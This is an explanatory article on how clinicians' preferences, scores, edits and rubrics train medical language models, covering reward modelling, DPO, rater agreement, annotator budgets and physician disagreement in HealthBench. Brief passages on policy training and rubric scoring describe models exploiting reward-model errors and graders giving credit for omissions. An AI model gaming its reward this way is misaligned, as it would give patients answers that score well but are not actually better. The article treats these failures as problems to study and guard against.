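# Training medical AI on the judgements of a few clinicians: disagreement, drift and unwritten standards

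## How clinicians' judgements become a training signal

Developers of medical AI train language models partly on the judgements of clinicians. They recruit an annotator pool, a group of doctors, nurses or other health professionals, and show them a model's answers to health questions. The clinicians choose between the answers, score them or correct them, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they favoured. The pools are small. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 111 physicians, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) drew on three psychiatrists.

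The statistical core of the method is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the idea to software agents, training them on a human overseer's choices between short segments of behaviour. By 2022, OpenAI had used the method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

### One choice, followed through training

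Suppose a patient writes that she has had a headache for three days and that ibuprofen has stopped helping, and asks whether she should worry. A model produces two answers. Answer A lists the warning signs that call for emergency care, such as a sudden severe onset, a stiff neck with fever, or weakness on one side, and tells her to see a doctor if the headache lasts. Answer B explains that frequent use of painkillers can itself cause headaches, asks how often she takes them, and suggests an appointment this week. Both are defensible. A clinician picks A, and that choice becomes a preference label, a record of which answer the clinician judged better.

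A developer collects thousands of these labels. The answers usually come from a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Clinicians compare answers instead of writing more replies for the model to copy because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and because qualities such as tone or safety seldom have a single correct wording.

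Next, the developer turns labels into scores by building a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score answers. The usual recipe is to take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and substitute one that produces a single number. The training data contain no target numbers, only winners and losers, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

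P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Say the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a 69% probability that a clinician prefers A. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the clinician actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

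Since she chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If she had chosen B, it would have been −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all the labels, which for this pair means moving the two scores further apart. The strength of this push equals the probability the model gave to the answer she didn't choose, which is 0.31. If she had chosen B, the scores would have been pushed the opposite way with a strength of 0.69. Labels that the model gave a low probability therefore affect the scores more than expected ones do, and a careless click on an easy pair can produce such a label.

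Two properties of the formula matter for small pools of clinicians. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability at 69%, so the scores rank answers to the same question but don't show whether any of them is good enough to send. The formula also has only one score per answer and doesn't account for who judged it. If ten clinicians compare A and B and seven choose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. That difference would be the same whether seven firmly preferred A and three firmly preferred B, or all ten found A slightly better and each chose B three times in ten.

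During reinforcement learning, the medical model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a limit, this tends to push the model towards text that exploits the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this step, also restricts the size of each update. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the total to 1. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference among a few clinicians into near-certainty in the model. If the starting model was equally likely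 to give A or B, a score difference of 0.8 makes A about 2.2 times as likely as B when β is 1, and about 3,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the relation in the last paragraph backwards. If the optimum multiplies starting probabilities by e^(r/β), then the score of an answer must equal β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one subtracts B's score from A's. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the model's own probabilities:

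loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))]

Here a is the log of the ratio of new to old probability for the chosen answer, and b is the same for the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue, with a much simpler procedure. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that each answer has a single score. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can do better when labels are scarce or that assumption fits badly, and both may well be true when only a few clinicians provide the judgements.

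### What each form of judgement leaves out

A comparison records which answer the clinician preferred, but not why or by how much. She may have picked A because it covered warning signs, because of its length, or because B asked about painkillers first, which she disliked. A reward model can fit any of these explanations. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

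Scores give more detail. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of potential harm, correctness, empathy and actionability. Separate scores let a developer tell a safe but cold answer from a warm but risky one. But each clinician uses the scale in their own way, so one can give a 4 where another gives a 2, even when every point has a written description. A low score also doesn't show the model what a better answer would contain.

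Clinicians' corrections can serve as a training signal. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that draft the note of a visit from a recording of the conversation, and they edit the draft before signing it. These edits accumulate through ordinary work, but the edited note doesn't show why the clinician made each change or where the new words came from. A doctor may add a laboratory result that the program never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied notes from 30,000 visits and estimated that over 45% of the edited ones contained at least one change that was not grounded, meaning that the information available to the model did not support it. A model trained on such edits learns to invent plausible results. Other edits reflect personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points over prose.

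The remaining form is the rubric, a list of checkable criteria for grading an answer. Rubrics include the reasons that comparisons leave out, and developers can derive a rubric from a comparison. Lyu and colleagues had physicians choose between two answers, had the language model GPT-5.1 draft 7 to 20 criteria in light of that choice, and then had physicians revise the draft until two of them accepted it. A rubric omits any criteria its writers did not think of. It can also miss how criteria interact. For example, a sensible warning can become alarming when it comes first and fills half the answer.

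### From rubric to reward

To train on a rubric, a developer needs to reduce it to a number. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion a weight, have another language model judge whether the answer meets it, and divide the weights of the criteria met by the total weight. Their weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they word positively ("avoids ..."). An invented rubric for the headache question would work like this:

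| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs that need emergency care | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Raises overuse of painkillers as a possible cause | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | met | met |
| Avoids a firm diagnosis | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Exchange the first two weights and B wins, so whoever sets the weights is making a clinical judgement too.

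Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and an algorithm called GRPO reinforced those that scored above their group's average. Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating worked better than the fixed sum. The test was 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% after training on overall ratings made without a rubric, and 34.8% after training with physicians' rubrics. With rubrics written by a language model, it scored 35.9% when the rubric writer could consult a reference answer and 32.0% when it could not. Expert knowledge seems to help whether it comes from the rubric or the reference answer. The size of the gain probably overstates how well the method works, though, because the training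 and test questions came from the same benchmark.

Under the rubric above, an empty reply would earn 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31 because it avoids a firm diagnosis. HealthBench's scoring prevents this. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes it as giving each criterion between −10 and 10 points and having a model judge whether the criterion is met. Faults subtract points, and the denominator includes only the positive points, so an empty reply earns nothing. When *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reworded the negative criteria as positive ones, every score went up because the models mostly avoided the listed faults anyway.

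The grader can fail as well. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents a failure it calls vacuous credit, in which grading models give high marks on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. Training then rewards the omission, however carefully clinicians wrote the criterion.

### Skilled judges without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human judges because a computer can check the result, and medical exam questions come with answer keys. A reply to a worried patient has no answer key. Several replies may be acceptable, and the consequences of a bad one may appear months later or the developer may never learn of them. Mental health is the extreme case, because nothing outside the clinicians' judgement can settle which answer was better. Jafari and colleagues note that biological tests in mental health mainly serve to rule out other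 explanations, and that standard questionnaires rely on what patients report about themselves.

Ordinary users are cheaper judges than physicians, but they often choose differently. Lyu and colleagues had three physicians relabel each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions that ordinary users had already compared. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. They also often disagreed with each other. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Medical training therefore changes the labels, but by less than one might expect.

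The other option is to have a language model supply the labels. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) built a complete medical pipeline, including DPO and a reward model, using preference labels from GPT-4. Human experts then checked 1,000 held-out test pairs. They discarded 223 and disagreed with GPT-4's preference on 163 of the remaining 777. Newer models would likely do better, but checking this still requires people whose judgement the developer has reason to trust.

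### Measuring agreement: kappa and the intraclass correlation

Without a key, the main check on a clinician is another clinician. Raw agreement overstates how well two of them match, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Kappa is agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

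*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, so observed agreement is 17/20 = 0.85. The first obstetrician calls 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. For preference labels with the two answers in random order, chance agreement is about one half, so clinicians who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of about 0.5. With three or more raters, researchers most often average over all pairs of raters.

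Kappa in this form suits choices between categories. For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between the things rated. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it in general terms as

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

If one clinician scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the estimated variance between answers is 1.67, the variance between the clinicians is 0.5, and there is no other error. The ICC for absolute agreement is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. The consistency ICC ignores constant differences in strictness, so it is 1 here, because the clinicians' scores differ by one point on every answer. They also rank the answers in the same order, so their labels would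 have matched if they had compared the answers in pairs. Pairwise comparisons remove the effect of a clinician's constant strictness or leniency, but scores pass it on to the model, so a developer who collects scores has reason to report both ICCs.

Jafari and colleagues obtained an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.269 over all eight factors, meaning that about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings reflected differences between the answers and the rest was disagreement and error. However, an ICC also falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters differ no more than before. The answers in this study came from four capable general-purpose models, and the psychiatrists' average ratings were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so a narrow range of quality may explain part of the low value.

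## Deciding how many clinicians to hire and how to use their hours

A developer has to decide how many clinicians to hire, how many answers to show them, and how many clinicians should judge each answer. The budget limits all three, and the number of judgements the developer can afford depends on the clinicians' hourly rate and how many judgements they make in an hour.

### What clinicians earn and how developers find them

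Many AI companies find clinicians through brokers, firms that recruit professionals as contractors and assign them to projects. Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023, is one of the largest. It pays around 30,000 people, from doctors and lawyers to cooks, often for clients such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Gold's CNN article *This doctor is training AI to do her job* reports that medicine is the third most common field Mercor hires from, after software engineering and finance, and that its experts can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour.

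Doctors' pay for this work varies widely. A listing for Mercor's Physician Talent Network offers up to $250 an hour, Moneywise reports, while medical work on the rival platform DataAnnotation starts at $50. Mercor says its average across all fields is $86 (Fortune, 2026). Job-board data are a rougher guide because they record offers, not earnings. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives median advertised rates for medicine and nursing of $180 at one platform and $37 at another in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. For comparison, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 for lawyers.

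Lyu and colleagues paid their 111 physicians $24 an hour. Their team is mostly from China's Ant Group, and the physicians probably worked in China, where doctors' salaries are lower. So a budget can buy ten times as many hours in one country as in another, which gives developers a reason to hire where clinicians are paid less. But guidelines, drug names and referral habits differ between countries, and a model trained on the cheaper labels may learn practices that don't suit the patients it is used for.

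Applicants to Mercor fill in a form and are then interviewed by an AI system that adapts its questions to their field. Existing contractors also bring in colleagues. Mercor's *Healthcare Expert*, a listing for international physicians, offers anyone who refers a recruit 20% of that person's earnings, up to a cap. Doctors tend to refer people they know, who often trained at the same hospital or work in the same specialty, so a pool that grows this way may have less varied outlooks than one would expect from its size. Available time also limits who joins. DataAnnotation tells applicants that most contributors work 10 to 50 or more hours a week between rotations, clinic hours or research, which probably suits trainees and part-time doctors better than a senior doctor with a full clinic. Outsiders can check little of this because contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Mercor also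 warns that projects may end early "depending on needs and performance", so the pool can change partway through.

Clinicians spend only part of their hours choosing between answers. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now trains models through Mercor, told Gold that she bases her questions on cases from her own practice. She words some as a worried parent would and others in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts also write a rubric with colleagues in their field before they grade, and Chiao steps in when an answer strikes her as misleading, alarmist or unsafe. A small pool therefore influences which questions the model trains on as well as which answers are preferred. If none of the clinicians has worked with newborns, the training data will probably include few questions about them.

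### How long a judgement takes

Lyu and colleagues report 632.2 person-hours for 7,034 items, or 5.4 minutes an item, shared among several physicians. Each item received three preference labels and an average of 1.34 rounds of rubric work by two physicians, or about 5.7 physician actions in total. If the reported hours cover all of these actions, each took about 57 seconds on average. If they cover only the rubric work, each rubric action took about two minutes.

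The nurse practitioners who worked for Jeong and colleagues took far longer. In each of two rounds, they spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements of individual edits, or 18 minutes per judgement. They then spent 30 hours on 90 comparisons between summaries of hospital stays, or 20 minutes per comparison. These totals are round, and the first two are identical, so they may be the time allotted rather than the time measured.

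Part of the gap comes from the tasks. To decide which of two summaries is better grounded, a clinician has to check both against the patient's earlier notes, and the study included only patients with at least ten of these. A physician who compares two chatbot answers needs only the question and the answers. Even so, 57 seconds is short. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a physician can read about 230 words in that time, and a pair of chatbot answers is often longer. A physician who handled the same item more than once would have saved some reading, which makes the figure a little less alarming.

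Neither team varied the time per judgement, so their results can't show how much more accurate clinicians would be if they took longer. The gain presumably depends on what the clinician has to notice. She can see in one reading that an answer is cold, or that it never mentions emergency care. Checking whether a dose is safe for someone with poor kidney function may take several minutes and a reference book. A clinician in a hurry is likely to judge the dosing answer by how complete and confident it looks, and the reward model then learns to give higher scores to answers that look complete and confident.

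More labels can make up for haste if the mistakes are random. Suppose a clinician picks the better answer with probability p. Her mistakes shrink any pattern in the labels by a factor of 2p − 1, and the number of labels needed to detect a faint pattern grows with the inverse square of its size. The value of a label is therefore roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. If a quick look gives p = 0.65 and a careful one gives p = 0.95, a quick label is worth 0.09 and a careful one 0.81. But in the 18 minutes a careful label takes, the clinician could give 19 quick labels on different pairs, which together are worth 1.7. The calculation fails if haste makes every clinician miss the same kind of error, such as a wrong dose in a fluent answer, because the 19 labels will then agree with one another and all be wrong.

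The cost of a dataset depends heavily on how long each judgement takes and the hourly pay. Lyu and colleagues spent $15,172.80, or $2.16 an item. If each of the 5.7 actions per item had taken 18 minutes at $250 an hour, the same dataset would have cost about $3 million. Written answers cost even more than judgements. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert questions that took about two hours each, or about $200 an answer.

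### More people, or more labels from each

Suppose clinicians score a model's answers and the developer wants to know the average quality. Some of the variation in the scores comes from the clinicians, because some are stricter than others. Call this fraction the rater share, ρ. If R raters give m scores each, the variance of the average is

variance = s² × (ρ/R + (1 − ρ)/(R × m))

where s² is the variance of a single score. Extra labels from the same people shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, the developer has to bring in more people. Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of labels, which is how many independent labels, each from a different clinician, would estimate the average equally well.

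Take ρ = 0.024, a share that sounds negligible. Three raters who give 360 scores each produce 1,080 labels, and the variance is s² × (0.0080 + 0.0009) = 0.0089 s². About 112 independent labels would do as well. If 186 raters give six scores each, their 1,116 labels are worth nearly 1,000. Three raters can never be worth more than 3/0.024 = 125 labels, however long they work. The loss is much worse if the rater share is larger:

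| Raters | Labels from each | Total labels | Effective number, ρ = 0.024 | Effective number, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 1,080 | 112 | 29 |
| 12 | 90 | 1,080 | 344 | 109 |
| 36 | 30 | 1,080 | 637 | 277 |
| 108 | 10 | 1,080 | 888 | 568 |
| 186 | 6 | 1,116 | 996 | 744 |

The formula assumes that everyone gives the same number of labels, which is unlikely when contractors choose their own hours. If one of ten clinicians gives half the labels and the other nine split the rest evenly, the first term is as large as it would be with 3.6 equal raters. A developer can avoid this by capping the number of labels from any one person.

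Why not hire a thousand clinicians and ask each for one label? Screening and training each of them costs money too. Imagine that adding a clinician uses three paid hours, a label takes six minutes, and the budget is 100 hours. With ρ = 0.024, three clinicians have time for 910 labels, worth 110 independent ones. Fifteen clinicians have time for only 550, but these are worth 296. With 30 clinicians, training uses up 90 of the hours, and the 100 labels that remain are worth 95. The best number of labels per clinician is

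m = √(k × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where k is the cost of adding a clinician divided by the cost of a label. Here k is 30, so the answer is about 35 labels each, which the budget allows for 15 clinicians. If ρ were 0.10, the best plan would be about 16 labels each from 21 or 22 clinicians. For comparison, the physicians hired by Lyu and colleagues gave an average of 190 preference labels each, on top of their work on rubrics.

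### New answers or second opinions

A developer can also choose between having clinicians label more answers and collecting several labels on each. Labelling more answers gives a better estimate of average quality. The share of variation that comes from the answers themselves is the ICC, which was 0.269 for the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues. A second label on the same answer repeats that share instead of sampling it afresh. Ignoring differences in how strictly clinicians grade, three labels on each of 360 answers (1,080 in total) estimate average quality only as precisely as 1,080 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 702 labels on different answers.

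The same goes for preference labels when the mistakes are random. Suppose each clinician picks the better answer 80% of the time. Single labels on 3,000 pairs are then worth 3,000 × (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 1,080 perfect labels. If the developer instead collects three labels on each of 1,000 pairs and takes the majority, each consensus label is right about 90% of the time, but together they are worth only about 627 perfect labels, roughly two fifths less than the single labels.

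There are still good reasons to pay for some second opinions. If only one clinician labels each pair of answers, the developer can't see where clinicians disagree. A test set needs more reliable labels than a training set because the developer will measure every later model against it. A wrong label on a question about chest pain can also do more harm than one on a question about a cough remedy. Sometimes the developer runs out of suitable pairs. Lyu and colleagues started with 103,575 questions that already had paired answers, but only 7,034 were medical. Once each of those pairs had a label, any further labels had to be second opinions unless someone collected new pairs. A reasonable compromise is to label most pairs once and send a random tenth to three clinicians, which raises the number of labels by only 20%.

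### What comparisons cancel and what they leave in

All the calculations with strictness apply to scores, since comparisons cancel it. They don't cancel a clinician's clinical outlook, her settled view of what good care requires. Her score for an answer can be written as

score = quality of the answer + her leniency + how well the answer fits her outlook + random error

Subtracting B's score from A's leaves the difference in fit. In the headache example, an emergency physician who has seen a colleague miss a brain haemorrhage may always prefer the answer that leads with warning signs, while a headache specialist may always prefer the one that asks about painkillers. Neither is careless, and each will make the same choice in hundreds of similar pairs. If clinicians were perfectly consistent in this way, ρ for such pairs would be 1 and the variance would be s²/R. The 1,080 labels from three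 clinicians would then give the same variance as three labels, one from each clinician.

Gold describes a case of this outside medicine. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier, and found that people disagree about what is funny. More jokes from the same comedians would not have helped, and Mercor's chief executive concluded that it needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place.

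A small panel can easily end up on the minority side of such a question. Suppose 60% of a profession would put the warning signs first, and a developer picks three of its members at random. The panel's majority contradicts the profession's whenever at most one of the three holds the common view, and the probability of that is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35

The same sum for larger panels and other divisions of opinion gives these chances of a contrary majority:

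| Share of the profession holding the view | Panel of 3 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43% | 38% | 31% |
| 60% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 70% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When the profession is split 60 to 40 on a question, a panel needs about 65 clinicians to reduce the risk that most of them hold the minority view to 5%. Three are often enough when nearly everyone agrees, so panel size matters most on questions that divide the profession.

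It also matters whether the same three people judge every pair. With a fixed panel, there is a 35% chance that the labels favour the profession's minority view on every pair that poses this choice, and the model then learns that view as though it were settled. If the developer instead draws three new clinicians for each pair from a large random pool, about 35% of the consensus labels still favour the minority view, but they are scattered across the pairs. The common view wins 65% of the time, so the reward model gives it the higher score, by ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.6. In a random pool of 111, the number that Lyu and colleagues hired, there would be less than a 2% chance that most clinicians held the minority view.

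These figures assume random selection, and brokers don't select at random. If nine recruits came through referrals as three groups of three friends who think alike, they would be no better than a panel of three, and the risk would rise from 27% to 35%. Systematic bias is worse, because hiring more people makes the error more likely. If 60% of the profession holds a view but only 45% of those willing to do this work do, perhaps because they are younger or more comfortable with patients relying on software, a panel of three would contradict the profession 57% of the time and a panel of 25 would do so 69% of the time. Setting quotas for specialty, country, seniority and type of practice would help the developer more than hiring more people from the same source.

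### Specialists or generalists

Setting quotas means deciding whether a specialist's label is worth its higher price. Lyu and colleagues recruited clinicians from many departments, with surgery and internal medicine the largest groups, to judge answers to questions that mostly came from the general public. Jeong and colleagues matched clinicians to the task more closely, choosing nurse practitioners with experience in hospital medicine to judge summaries of hospital stays. Neither team set out to compare specialists with generalists, so the case for either depends mostly on reasoning about the errors each is likely to make.

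If clinicians' errors are random, comparing the value of their labels with the price shows roughly whom to hire. Suppose a specialist costs $250 an hour and a generalist $100, so that one specialist label costs as much as 2.5 generalist labels. If the specialist picks the better answer 85% of the time and the generalist 75%, their labels are worth 0.49 and 0.25. The specialist's label is worth about twice as much but costs two and a half times as much, so the generalist is the better buy. If the generalist is right only 70% of the time, the specialist's label is worth three times as much, and the specialist is the better buy. A five-point difference in accuracy is enough to change the decision, and few developers will know either group's accuracy in advance. They could measure it in a pilot in which both groups label pairs where one answer contains a known error. With 200 such pairs, the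 margin of error on each group's accuracy would be about six percentage points, so the pilot could detect a large gap but not a small one.

If most generalists don't know that two drugs interact, a majority vote among them will confirm the mistake, and one specialist is more useful than any number of them. This is a reason to send questions about rare diseases and unusual drugs to specialists whatever the pilot finds. Specialists are less clearly the right choice for questions about how soon to investigate a symptom, or how much to tell a worried patient, because they see an unusual selection of patients. A cardiologist mostly meets people with palpitations after another doctor has decided that they need a cardiologist, so a panel of cardiologists may favour more tests than a family doctor would order for the same message.

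## Measuring how much clinicians disagree and where

A developer can check how far clinicians agree if at least two of them judged the same answers independently. HealthBench, a large public example, includes conversations, rubrics and physicians' marks for comparing an automatic grader with human ones. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to find out where the disagreement comes from.

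A physician reads a model's answer in a conversation and marks one criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas call each combination of conversation, answer and criterion a case. For the headache question, answer A with the criterion "names warning signs that need emergency care" would be one case, and answer B with the same criterion would be another. The data contain 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, covering 34 criteria. Most cases (94.1%) have marks from exactly two physicians, and the rest have marks from three to five.

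The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had two graders, those rates would give this pattern in 1,000 cases:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 657 | 113 |
| First physician: not met | 113 | 117 |

When one physician marks a criterion as met, the other agrees 657 times out of 770, or 85%. When one marks it as not met, the other agrees 117 times out of 230, or 51%. That is better than the 23% expected by chance, but physicians agree far less about faults than about merits, and a developer needs to know the faults to improve the model.

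Two physicians who marked at random at these rates would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. The observed agreement is 77.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.36.

### Dividing up the variation

To see what produces the differences between marks, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model of the form

mark = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + residual

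The residual is whatever the other terms leave over. A variance decomposition then gives the share of the total variation that belongs to each term:

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A physician who is one standard deviation more lenient than average marks criteria as met about 7 percentage points more often. A criterion that is one standard deviation easier than average is marked as met about 17 points more often. Physicians' general strictness therefore explains little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

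Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the shares with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the difference between a strict judge and a lenient one. Pattern noise is a judge's own reaction to particular cases, such as the emergency physician's preference for headache answers that lead with warning signs. Occasion noise is the variation within one judge, who might mark the same case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 2.4% to level noise and the 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together.

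### What the residual contains

The second identification goes too far because the model has no term for the case. If every physician agrees that answer A names the warning signs and answer B does not, A's marks are all 1 and B's are all 0. The criterion is the same and the physicians may be too, so the model can only put this difference in the residual, even though nobody disagreed.

The split rate gives a way to separate the two. If a fraction p of physicians would mark a case as met, the variance of the marks within that case is p(1 − p), and the probability that two physicians disagree is 2p(1 − p). The average variance within cases is therefore half the disagreement rate, or 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125. Dividing by the total variance of 0.1807 gives 62%. General strictness accounts for 2.4 points of this, which leaves about 60 for pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 38% of the variation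 lies between cases, and the criterion explains 15.8 points of it:

| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness (level noise) | 2.4% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 60% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Real differences between cases with the same criterion | 22% |

So about a quarter of the residual reflects answers that actually differed. Disagreement is still the largest component, but the headline figure overstates it.

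This calculation is approximate. It treats every case as having two graders, although some had more, and larger groups are more likely to split. Borgohain and Mariathas use a measure that corrects for group size and puts disagreement at 22.0%, which would lower the share within cases to 61% and raise kappa to 0.38. The calculation also divides a simple count by a total from a fitted model, and assumes that the physicians who shared a case marked it independently and were a typical pair.

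When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician have a separate leniency for each criterion, the criterion's share of the variation fell to half the figure in the table and the residual stayed the same. About 8% of the variation would then come from lasting differences in how individual physicians read individual criteria, more than three times the share from general strictness. Disagreement still makes up 62% of the variation in all, so the part of the residual that reflects real differences between cases would rise from 22 to about 30 percentage points.

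Lasting differences of this kind affect how many physicians a developer should hire. The 2.4% corresponds to a rater share ρ of 0.024, which applies when a developer averages over all criteria. On any single criterion, the rater share would be closer to (2.4 + 7.9) / (100 − 7.9) = 0.11. Three physicians would then be worth at most about 27 independent labels on that criterion, however many answers they marked, compared with 125 if they differed only in general strictness.

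Borgohain and Mariathas call the 2.4% a physician ICC and note that another study found a much higher ICC, 0.43, between clinicians who used rating scales. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.43 measures agreement, so higher is better, while the 2.4% is the share of variation that comes from the raters, so lower is better. The HealthBench figure to compare with 0.43 is the 38% of variation that lies between cases, which is quite close.

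### Which cases divide physicians

A developer would save money if some visible feature showed in advance which answers needed a second opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas tested many features and found little that predicted disagreement. They had a language model sort the conversations into 26 medical specialties. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine. Vascular surgery had the highest rate, 31.8%, but only 44 cases. Disagreement rates differed somewhat across the specialties overall, but none of 300 comparisons between two specialties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

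Physicians also did not disagree less when they graded cases in their own field. This is only weak evidence that specialists are not worth their price. The physicians were anonymous, so Borgohain and Mariathas could only roughly infer each one's specialty from the cases that person graded. Specialists could also be right more often than generalists even if they agree with each other no more often.

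The wording of the material was almost as uninformative. One model predicted splits from features such as the length of the answer, the length of the criterion and the number of graders. Its AUC was 0.58, meaning that it ranked a random split case above a random unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second model, which used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), had an AUC of 0.485, no better than chance. Criteria that called for a value judgement rather than a check of fact or procedure produced more disagreement, but this distinction explained only about 1% of it.

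Borgohain and Mariathas report that about 97% of disagreement remains unexplained, but much of that may be luck that no feature could predict. With two graders, each case either splits or doesn't, and that outcome is partly chance. Suppose half of all cases have a 5% chance of splitting and the other half a 40% chance, which averages to the observed 22.5%. Knowing which half each case belonged to would be very useful to a developer deciding which cases need a second opinion. Yet it would explain only 18% of the variance in observed splits, because even a case with a 40% chance usually doesn't split. Using more graders per case would help show how much of the unexplained disagreement is luck.

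Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by its share of "met" marks and found that disagreement peaked in the middle range and fell towards both ends. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of marks were "met", and on 38.5% of cases in the lowest group, which covers every share below one half. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since marks that are nearly all "met" leave little room for a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question and measured quality from the other marks, the pattern remained but explained 3.0% of the variance instead of 8.3%.

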